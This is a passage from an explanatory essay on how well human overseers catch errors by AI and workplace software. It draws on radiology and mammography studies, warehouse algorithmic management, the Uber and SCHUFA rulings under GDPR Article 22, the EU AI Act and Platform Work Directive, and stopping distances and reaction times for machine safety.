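If overseers always deferred too much, the remedy would be to make them more suspicious. But experts also ignore AI that is right.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average.

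To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information. In simplified form, their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,A + d\,R$$

Here *p* is the probability of disease that the radiologist reports after seeing the AI's estimate, *R* is her own opinion beforehand, in log odds, and *A* is the strength of the AI's evidence, also in log odds. If she combined the two perfectly, the weights *b* and *d* would both equal 1, provided *A* counted only what the AI added to her own reading. The radiologists gave their own opinions a weight of 0.87 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26.

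For example, a radiologist might put the probability of disease at 50%, while the AI's evidence favours disease by nine to one. If that evidence is independent of her own, she should raise her estimate to 90%. If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, she raises it to only about 64%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

A radiologist who gave the AI too little weight would still adjust her estimate in the right direction and would lose only some of the AI's help. But the radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its score came from the same X-ray, and this mistake could move their estimates in the wrong direction. An uncertain score might reflect a faint shadow that the radiologist had already considered, and she would then count the shadow twice. The AI's estimates improved the radiologists'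 accuracy when the AI was confident that disease was absent, and reduced it when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but made those who had been correctly confident that the patient was healthy less accurate.

These gains and losses cancelled out, which suggests that a person and an AI won't automatically correct each other. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's estimate with their own reading better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the estimate. But radiologists did better when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw, and a perfect combination of human and AI readings would have beaten the AI alone. An overseer in a warehouse likewise adds most when she knows something the software doesn't, such as that a contractor is working behind the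 shelves today.

Radiologists also discount AI when real patients are involved. In a breast-screening trial with 54,991 women, radiologists discussed each examination that a radiologist or the AI had flagged and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that they recalled 14.2% of women (263 of 1,858) when only one radiologist had flagged the examination, but 4.6% (86 of 1,886) when only the AI had. Yet 22% of the women recalled because of the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled because of a radiologist.

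That comparison favors the AI, because radiologists who recall only its most suspicious flags will find cancer in more of them. Counting cancers per flag is fairer. The AI's 1,886 flags led to 19 cancer diagnoses and the radiologists' 1,858 led to 9, even though the radiologists dismissed far more of the AI's flags. These figures don't show how many of the 1,800 dismissed AI flags were cancers. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, radiologists recalled 57.2% of women flagged by two radiologists, but 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI. Among the women recalled, those flagged by one radiologist and the AI had the highest cancer rate, at 25%.

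Under-use of this kind could also hurt workers. If a manager dismisses a camera's correct warning about a blind corner or a heat sensor's correct alarm, the worker remains exposed to the hazard, just as when a manager accepts a false all-clear.

### Deferring and overriding too much

An overseer can make both mistakes at once, and the damage from needless overrides grows as the AI gets better. Suppose a share *e* of the AI's decisions are wrong. The overseer reverses a share *H* of the wrong ones and a share *F* of the right ones, and every reversal turns a wrong decision into a right one or the other way round. She reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if

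$$H \times e > F \times (1 - e)$$

Suppose the AI makes 100 decisions and 10 are wrong. The overseer reverses half of the wrong decisions and one in ten of the right ones. That removes 5 errors and adds 9, leaving 14 wrong decisions even though she caught half of the AI's errors. If the AI were wrong only once in 100 decisions, an overseer with the same catch rate could reverse at most about one in 200 of its correct decisions without increasing the number of errors.

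However, an overseer who introduces more errors than they correct can still prevent injuries. If the nine needless reversals each stop a robot for a minute and the five useful ones each keep it from hitting someone, the overseer is well worth having. But if a needless reversal restarts a robot that had correctly stopped for a person, it could injure that person. An employer should therefore assess overrides that stop a machine separately from those that keep it going.

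Hundreds of experiments have tested whether people and AI do better together, but most measure the quality of the joint result rather than how often people catch the AI's errors. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI beat about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. An example in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) shows how both can be true. People alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%.

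An earlier analysis by the same three researchers in 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes that analysis's finding that the two together beat the person by 0.46 where the person was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Employers often buy AI because it outperforms their staff, and in those cases a person's changes tend to make the results worse.

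Overseers may still be useful there, because these experiments score average performance over all cases, while safety depends on a few dangerous ones. The results also vary so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any single workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI did different parts of the job, although they warn that other features of those experiments could explain this. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

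Large medical programmes show that combining human and AI judgement can work in practice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women in Germany. Radiologists read each mammogram first, and an alert appeared if they called it normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also sent 8,032 examinations for further discussion although the AI had tagged them as normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

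So the radiologists considered the AI's assessment but did not always follow it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they did not recall more women when using it. But they chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do.

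German radiologists found 20 cancers after overruling an AI's "normal" tag, which is among the best evidence in this field that overseers catch an AI's dangerous errors in real work. Overruling the tag also led to nearly 1,900 recalls that found no cancer, or about 95 for each cancer found. If a factory overseer stopped a machine for 95 false alarms for each real danger, managers would probably soon tell the overseer to stop it less often, although catching the danger might well justify the false alarms.

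### From vignettes to work

Most of the evidence for excessive deference comes from *vignettes*, short invented cases in which nobody suffers if the participant is wrong. People might take more care when somebody can get hurt. Two of the experiments give some reason to doubt that lack of effort is the main problem, since bonuses for accuracy made no difference to the people who checked emissions figures or the radiologists who read chest X-rays. But the people checking emissions figures could win only 75 pence, a much weaker incentive than the fear of causing an injury.

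Agarwal and colleagues offer better evidence. They compared their participants with the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. This suggests that the participants showed similar skill and effort to radiologists at work. The comparison doesn't show that radiologists respond to AI the same way in an experiment as in a hospital, because it covered diagnoses, and the original readers had not taken part in the test with AI.

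Overseers seem to err in different directions in different settings. They mostly followed wrong advice in the vignettes with planted errors, but mostly rejected the AI's advice in the breast-screening trial with real patients. The stakes may partly explain the difference, but so may the study designs. An experiment full of wrong suggestions gives people many chances to defer wrongly, while a screening programme in which the AI raises many false alarms gives them many chances to dismiss it. Vignettes are therefore a good way to find out which mistakes people are prone to, but a poor guide to how often overseers will make them in everyday work.

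The studies also tend to be short. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured immediate performance on a task instead of what happened to patients. An overseer who works with the same system for a year could learn its weaknesses or stop questioning it.

In all these experiments and trials, a wrong judgement would have harmed a patient, a student or nobody at all. The closest to a worker was a job applicant. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Without its suggestions, their choices showed little bias. When the suggestions were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time. The CVs were artificial too, and the senior researcher, Aylin Caliskan, explains that "getting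 access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible" because of privacy concerns.

The same obstacle probably applies to data on dismissals, quotas and near misses, which employers hold and have little reason to publish. Even the Ohio compensation claims, which concern injured workers, contain no information about the overseer. To learn how well overseers judge errors that endanger workers, researchers would need an employer's log of each warning or decision, whether the overseer accepted it, and what happened next, including cases in which she wrongly disagreed.

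The results could differ from those in medicine in opposite directions for pickers and managers. A picker who watches the robots around her is protecting her own body, so she has a strong reason to stop a machine at the slightest doubt. A manager who reviews a colleague's low rating faces no physical risk, and may have to explain to her own boss why she overruled the software. The experiments on teachers and trainee radiologists are a better guide to the manager's behavior than to the picker's.

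## Whether the overseer has the power to overrule

A manager who correctly judges that the software is wrong about a colleague must also be able to overrule it. She needs a way to reject the software's decision, enough time and information to justify doing so, and an employer who won't hold it against her. Algorithmic management is the main test of this third step, because the software may set the pace of work, fill the shifts and draft the warnings or dismissals, while the employer promises that a manager reviews them.

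### How a review becomes a formality

A warehouse might use software that compares each picker's speed with a target and drafts a warning for anyone who falls short. The picker gets the warning only if a manager approves it. The manager's approval officially keeps a human in the loop, but it can become a formality even if everyone acts in good faith.

The manager may miss wrong warnings when the software drafts more than she can check. Suppose it drafts 300 a week and 30 are wrong, perhaps because a jammed conveyor held the picker up. A proper check, including a talk with the picker, takes 15 minutes, so checking them all would take 75 hours. If the manager has five hours a week for this, she can check 20 warnings. If she chooses them at random, about two of them will be wrong. Even with perfect judgement and full authority to cancel both, she would catch less than 7% of the wrong warnings.

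The screen may also leave out the reasons for a low score. It might show "87% of target: issue warning" but not the jam, the weight of the items or the hour the picker spent training a new colleague. The manager has to collect those facts herself, which is why a check takes so long. If the screen displayed them and a check took three minutes, she could check 100 warnings and find about ten wrong ones. The vendor's design of the screen therefore affects how much power she has. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One concern the managers raised was that they couldn't easily follow the logic of such software.

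Extra work and the risk of blame can also discourage a manager from cancelling a warning. Approving one takes a single click, while cancelling it may take a written justification. In the experiment on emissions figures, having to type in a correction made people flag fewer errors. A manager's employer can also count her cancellations, compare her with other managers and ask why her team is the slowest. She may be blamed if she cancels a correct warning, whereas the picker suffers if she approves a wrong one. She may therefore approve a warning that she believes is probably wrong, and better training in judgement wouldn't help.

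After a year, the employer may take a high approval rate as proof that the software is accurate and cut the time for reviews. But managers would also approve nearly all the warnings if they had stopped reading them.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to address these problems in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations that automate decisions about people. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the regulator requires in the draft that reviewers have the power to overrule the algorithm and use that power when necessary, and warns that an organisation's culture can get in the way. The regulator published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports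 that the regulator expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. In the warehouse example, those factors would include the jammed conveyor.

To show that managers use their authority "when necessary", an employer would have to properly investigate a sample of warnings and compare the findings with the managers' decisions. Counting cancellations isn't enough, because a manager might cancel warnings at random to look independent.

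### How the pace of work can injure people

A picker can lose her job over a wrong warning, but a target can lead to injuries even when the software makes no errors. If the software resets the target each month to match the fastest third of pickers, those who fear a warning speed up, which raises the next target. After three increases of 5%, a target of 100 items an hour becomes about 116.

At 116 items an hour, a picker has 31 seconds for each item instead of 36, and lifts 128 more items in an eight-hour shift. She can save those five seconds by walking faster, lifting less carefully, or taking shorter breaks. If the software doesn't subtract breaks from her working time, a ten-minute break puts her about 19 items behind. A target can therefore lead to the skipped water and bathroom breaks that Parker described to Congress, even if the employer formally allows breaks.

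The risk of a warning for any slow hour adds stress to the strain. Shift software can make this worse by changing workers' hours at short notice, which makes it harder to plan their sleep, and a tired picker is in more danger near a forklift. A manager who can approve or reject a single shift may have no power to change the rule that produced it.

*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon's warehouses by majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee, describes how an internal Amazon team, working on a project called Soteria, found a link between speed and injuries. The team's recommendations included suspending discipline for workers who missed speed requirements, which Amazon's leaders declined to do. Amazon disputes the committee's conclusions and says that a later internal review found the Soteria analysis flawed. If the committee staff are right,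 the people who correctly identified the danger could only give advice. A manager reviewing warnings one at a time would have had even less influence over the pace.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

European judges have examined such reviews under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. As the Court of Justice of the European Union set out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Article 22 protects people from decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

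If a person makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe their decisions as human ones, and courts have to find out whether that is true.

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. The company said that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then examined other facts before deciding. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that the two had to agree. In 2021 the district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention". But the ruling is weak evidence that the reviews worked, because the drivers hadn't contested Uber's description and Dutch courts in civil cases treat uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

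On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) notes that Uber's messages to drivers didn't name any specific conduct and that the risk team worked in Kraków, Poland. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the dispute adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team talked to a suspended driver and then decided whether to close the account.

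The judges treated the fourth driver differently. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved.

An interview is better evidence than a job title, but it doesn't show that the interviewer could have changed the outcome. Uber could have made a stronger case with a record of how many fraud signals its team had rejected, and why. The judges ruled on the evidence Uber gave them, so their decision doesn't prove that the team never rejected a signal.

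Requiring two people to agree should protect drivers, but only if they judge each case independently. If each rejected 60% of the false fraud signals, regardless of what the other did, only 16% would get past both. If both read the same report from the software and tended to trust it, the second reviewer would add little protection.

The appeal court also ruled that day on what Uber and its competitor Ola had to tell drivers about their software. Ola drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how Ola allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the company. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reports that the companies had to disclose which factors went into the decisions and roughly how much weight each one had. Later in 2023 a court found that Uber had not followed the order, and Uber was ordered to pay €584,000, according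 to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* from the drivers' union ADCU.

Metikoš objects to the part of the rulings that limits this right to information to fully automated decisions, even though an algorithm can play a crucial role in a decision that a person formally makes. Because of this limit, the interviewed driver also lost the request for information. On this reading of the law, adding a person to the process can leave a worker with less access to the reasons for a dismissal. Metikoš prefers the broader view of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that wasn't fully automated.

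### Scores that people merely follow

In the Uber case, the judges asked what the reviewers had done. Later in 2023, the Court of Justice considered a case in which people could make their own decision but nearly always followed a score.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The lender couldn't have explained the score because it hadn't calculated it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have had to give her the reasons.

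The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's account that, in practice, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that bank staff's involvement made no difference because they followed the score almost every time. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the judges also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. That would help workers who don't know that software rated them.

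A dismissed worker could use the same argument against an employer whose managers accept nearly every recommendation to dismiss. The argument might fail, since the case concerned credit and the court did not specify how often a score can be followed before it is too often. Frequent agreement may also be innocent, because managers should nearly always agree with software that is nearly always right.

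An employer can distinguish the two by auditing a sample. The managers can't have caught more errors than the number of recommendations they reversed, so

$$\text{catch rate} \le \frac{\text{share of recommendations reversed}}{\text{share of recommendations that are wrong}}$$

The share of recommendations that managers reverse doesn't show on its own whether their review works, but comparing it with an audit can show that they catch few of the errors. If an audit finds that 10% of the recommendations are wrong and managers reverse 3%, they catch at most 30% of the errors, even if every reversal is correct. If only 1% are wrong, the same managers might be catching all of them.

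In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. The ruling should make it easier to contest an automated dismissal, though it doesn't resolve Metikoš's objection about decisions in which a person takes part.

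### Suspensions without a reviewer

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed accounts when ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

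Uber disputes this and has appealed. According to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. The courts have not yet decided who is right about the permanent deactivations.

Temporary suspensions also matter, because a driver earns nothing through Uber during one. If a company uses human reviewers only for permanent decisions, a driver may lose a week's income before anyone looks at a wrong suspension. The legal process is even slower. The French regulator received the complaint in 2020, so the drivers waited about six years for a decision, which can still be appealed.

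In a newer case, a class action in the Netherlands, WIE International claims that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets the driver's pay for each ride and chooses who gets the ride. Nobody could review each of these decisions before a car sets off, but a person could review the rules behind them, including whether low pay pushes drivers into longer and more tiring hours. That would be human in command. If the claim succeeds, companies may have to find a way to involve people in thousands of small decisions, or rely on one of the article's exceptions.

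### What the rules require

Most of these laws and proposals require a company to assign someone to oversight or review, or to show that a person was really involved. None sets a minimum share of errors that this person must catch.

| Rule | Main requirement | Does it require proof that oversight works? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No fully automated decisions with serious effects, with three exceptions | Only that a person was really involved |
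| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must make high-risk systems that people can oversee and override | Partly: the developer must show that the design allows effective oversight |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Employers must choose overseers with competence, training, authority and support | No, only that a suitable person has the job |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | A person must decide on suspensions and dismissals | Partly: platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers |
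| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Workers can get an explanation and a human review | No, only a reasoned reply |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 12 | Platforms must assess and prevent risks to health and safety | Partly: they must assess whether their safeguards suit the risks |
| California privacy rules | Notice and other rights, unless a qualified person is involved in the decision | Only that the person has the knowledge and authority |
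| California's SB 7 (vetoed) | A person must review dismissals that rely mainly on software | No |
| No Robot Bosses Act (US bill) | Human oversight before an employer uses the software's output | Partly: tests of the software, not of the overseer |

The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply, and Uber lost its appeal partly because it couldn't. But a company could prove that its reviewers read every file and talk to every driver, and still not know whether they catch one wrong dismissal in ten or nine in ten.

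### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the employer. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. High-risk systems include software that employers use to recruit, promote or dismiss people, monitor their performance, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits.

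The developer must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Biber welcomed this requirement in an earlier draft of the Act, but also cited Ben Green's finding that people are unable to do the oversight such policies require. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The employer must also monitor the system and inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it at work.

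How much protection this gives depends on what counts as "support". The warehouse manager with five hours to review 300 warnings might have excellent training and full authority to cancel any of them, yet she could catch only two wrong ones a week. A regulator could reasonably decide that support includes enough time, and then her employer would be breaking the law. But the employer would pass an inspection if regulators asked only for a name, a training certificate and a job description.

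Article 14 comes closer to requiring results, because a system must be one that people can oversee effectively. But developers of staff-management software generally assess their own compliance, and the Act doesn't require them to test overseers with planted errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) also covers the overseer's expertise and intentions, which a developer can't build into an interface.

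None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Staff-management software and other systems that are high-risk because of how people use them now have until December 2, 2027, 16 months later than the original date. The deadline for AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product moved by a year, to August 2, 2028. Until then, workers in the EU have to rely on the GDPR, existing safety law and, if they work through an app, a newer directive.

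### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. It deals with the weaknesses of human review in more detail than the AI Act does.

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the authority to override the systems' decisions. The article also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline or other bad treatment for doing this job. This helps a manager who might otherwise approve a doubtful warning because she fears for her position, although she might find it hard to prove that a poor appraisal was punishment for cancelling warnings.

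At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, involving workers' representatives in the process. Of these rules, this one comes closest to measuring results. An evaluation could reveal that a third of suspended couriers had done nothing wrong, which would show that the reviewers were failing. But a platform could report average pay and the number of complaints without checking whether its suspensions were correct.

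Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system made or supported. The word "supported" closes the gap that Metikoš found in the Dutch rulings, because a courier whose account a manager closed on the software's advice is entitled to an explanation too. Workers can also request a review, and the platform must give them a precise written reply within two weeks.

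Article 12 requires platforms to assess the risks that their automated systems pose, including accidents and stress, and bars them from using these systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. This rule could apply to a delivery target that is too fast to meet safely. However, it covers only people in an employment relationship, which excludes a courier who is genuinely self-employed. The directive also leaves out a picker who works directly for a retailer, even if similar software sets her pace.

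Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that only four of the 27 member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so, and found that about half of the other countries were still debating their laws. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

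Most of the about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps can't yet rely on the directive, because a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until a country has put it into national law. A courier in Paris or Berlin, for example, can't yet demand that a platform reply within two weeks. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Stawiska adds that unions fear some governments will take the opportunity to weaken their existing labour laws.

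### Proposals in the United States

US lawmakers have proposed similar rules. The No Robot Bosses Act, which Senators Bob Casey and Brian Schatz introduced in 2023, would have barred employers from relying only on automated systems for employment decisions. It also called for testing the software before use and for independent human oversight of its output. Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended.

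California came closer with SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review its output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files or the views of colleagues. This would have made it harder to approve a dismissal based on a single score, but the bill didn't require evidence that reviewers changed any outcomes. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it was so broad it covered even harmless tools.

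California's privacy agency has adopted narrower rules, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027. They apply to software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions on matters such as hiring, work assignments, pay and dismissal. An employer can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is clearer than the wording of Article 22, but it creates the same incentive to involve a person in name only. The conditions also don't mention time, so the manager with five hours for 300 warnings might easily meet the first and third but fail the second for all but 20 warnings.

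An older California law, AB 701, limits the pace of work. Since 2022, it has barred large warehouses from enforcing quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. Employers must describe each quota in writing. A worker who believes a quota has broken these rules can request the last 90 days of her own speed data, which gives her a way to challenge the quota even if her manager has no power to change it.

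## Whether the overseer can act in time

An overseer who stops a robot half a second late can't undo the injury, whereas a manager who approves a mistaken warning to a worker can withdraw it the next day. This is true even if the overseer noticed the danger, judged it correctly and had full authority to stop the robot. Acting in time, the fourth step, is often the hardest where machines can strike or crush people, but it is also the easiest to calculate.

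### From seconds to metres

The time from the first sign of danger to a standstill has four parts. The overseer has to see the danger, decide to stop the machine and reach the control, and then the machine has to stop.

Safety engineers already convert such times into distances when they decide where to put a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops a machine when someone breaks one of them. The traditional formula is

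$$S = K \times T + C$$

*S* is the smallest safe distance between the light curtain and the dangerous part, *K* is how fast a person approaches, and *T* is the time until the machine has stopped. *C* allows for how far someone can reach past the beams before the curtain responds.

The formula comes from the international standard ISO 13855, whose third edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). That edition replaces *C* with two terms. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new version as

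$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

*D*<sub>DS</sub> covers reach, and *Z* covers supplemental distances, which DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, says depend on the application. The approach speed, *K*, is still 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2 metres a second for a moving hand or arm.

Suppose someone walks towards a robot arm, and the light curtain and the arm together need 0.5 seconds to stop the arm. The curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the arm, plus the two allowances. If an overseer who takes two seconds to react has to trigger the stop, the distance grows to 4 metres plus the allowances. The breakdown of those two seconds below is only an illustration.

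| Step | Time | Distance the person walks |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the danger | 0.5 s | 0.8 m |
| Overseer decides to stop the arm | 0.8 s | 1.3 m |
| Overseer reaches the button | 0.7 s | 1.1 m |
| Arm stops | 0.5 s | 0.8 m |
| Total | 2.5 s | 4.0 m |

The standard sets distances for safety devices, so the 4 metres isn't a legal limit for overseers, but it does show how much distance a human reaction requires. A faster brake would help only a little, because the overseer's reaction takes up four-fifths of the time. Moving the button closer to her could help more, because if she has to walk 3 metres to reach it, the other person gets 3 metres closer while she walks.

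When the machine moves too, the gap closes faster. If a mobile robot travels at 1.5 metres a second towards a picker who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the gap shrinks by 6.2 metres during a two-second reaction, before the robot begins to brake. BSI's *Safety of machinery* lists a separate calculation for mobile machines among the new edition's main changes. In a warehouse, the available distance is often much shorter. If a picker steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres ahead of the robot, the robot reaches her in 1.3 seconds even if she then stands still.

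### How long people take to respond

Real reaction times vary widely, so two seconds is only a convenient assumption. The best measurements come from research on cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's signal and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

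An analysis of 520 takeover cases in Liang and colleagues' review found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues also calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from the data in another analysis, which covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. The drivers in that analysis may have been faster because they were already watching the road.

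The average takeover time can be misleading because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. A system designed around the average would not give them enough time.

Liang and colleagues also list averages and standard deviations for individual experiments. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed reaction times, these figures give a rough estimate of how many people would start to act within a given time:

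| Time available | Quiet road, no other task | Dense traffic, no other task | Quiet road, reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 3 s | 72% | 37% | 44% |
| 5 s | 98% | 89% | 82% |
| 7 s | Nearly 100% | 99% | 95% |

The figures are for younger drivers. Almost everyone responds when they have plenty of time. With two or three seconds, small differences in the situation greatly affect the chance of acting in time, which is the last probability in the catch-rate formula. The estimates are probably too pessimistic for the shortest times, because people hurry when they can see that a collision is close. But Liang and colleagues note that people under such pressure also tend to overreact and drive worse.

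Many things can slow a driver's response. Dense traffic raised the average response time from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds in one experiment, while a phone conversation added at most about 0.4 seconds. Fatigue and drowsiness can also slow people. One experiment found that older drivers responded more slowly, but another found no difference by age. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual warning alone, but 1.88 seconds when they also felt a vibration.

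In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended warning time for drivers ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, it exceeds the driver's takeover time by 6 seconds, because drivers still need time to avoid an accident after they start to steer. A very early warning can also fail, since drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

Pressing a stop button is simpler than steering a car, so an overseer in a warehouse might be faster than these drivers. But the drivers had only one vehicle to think about, and they received a request when they needed to act. An overseer of ten robots may have to notice the danger without an alert and then work out which robot to stop.

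### Out of the loop

Liang and colleagues report that the time drivers need to get physically ready to take over, for example by putting their hands back on the wheel, changes little from one situation to another. The time until they deliberately control the car varies much more. Takeovers therefore seem to be slow largely because drivers need time to understand the situation.

Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. Someone who has been letting a car drive itself must first work out what it is doing and why, while someone who has been driving already knows her speed, which car is about to pull out and how she planned to respond. This problem can occur on the first day with a new system, unlike the loss of skill that comes from months without practice.

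Suppose an overseer looks up and sees a robot reversing in an aisle. It may be making way for another robot, or it may have lost track of its position. If she stops it, it might block another robot, but if she waits to find out, it might hit someone. A colleague driving the robot by hand would know why it was reversing.

Taking control also doesn't end the danger immediately. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied 6,206 takeovers recorded on ordinary roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. They left out takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Unlike the drivers in most experiments, these drivers often took over without a request from the car.

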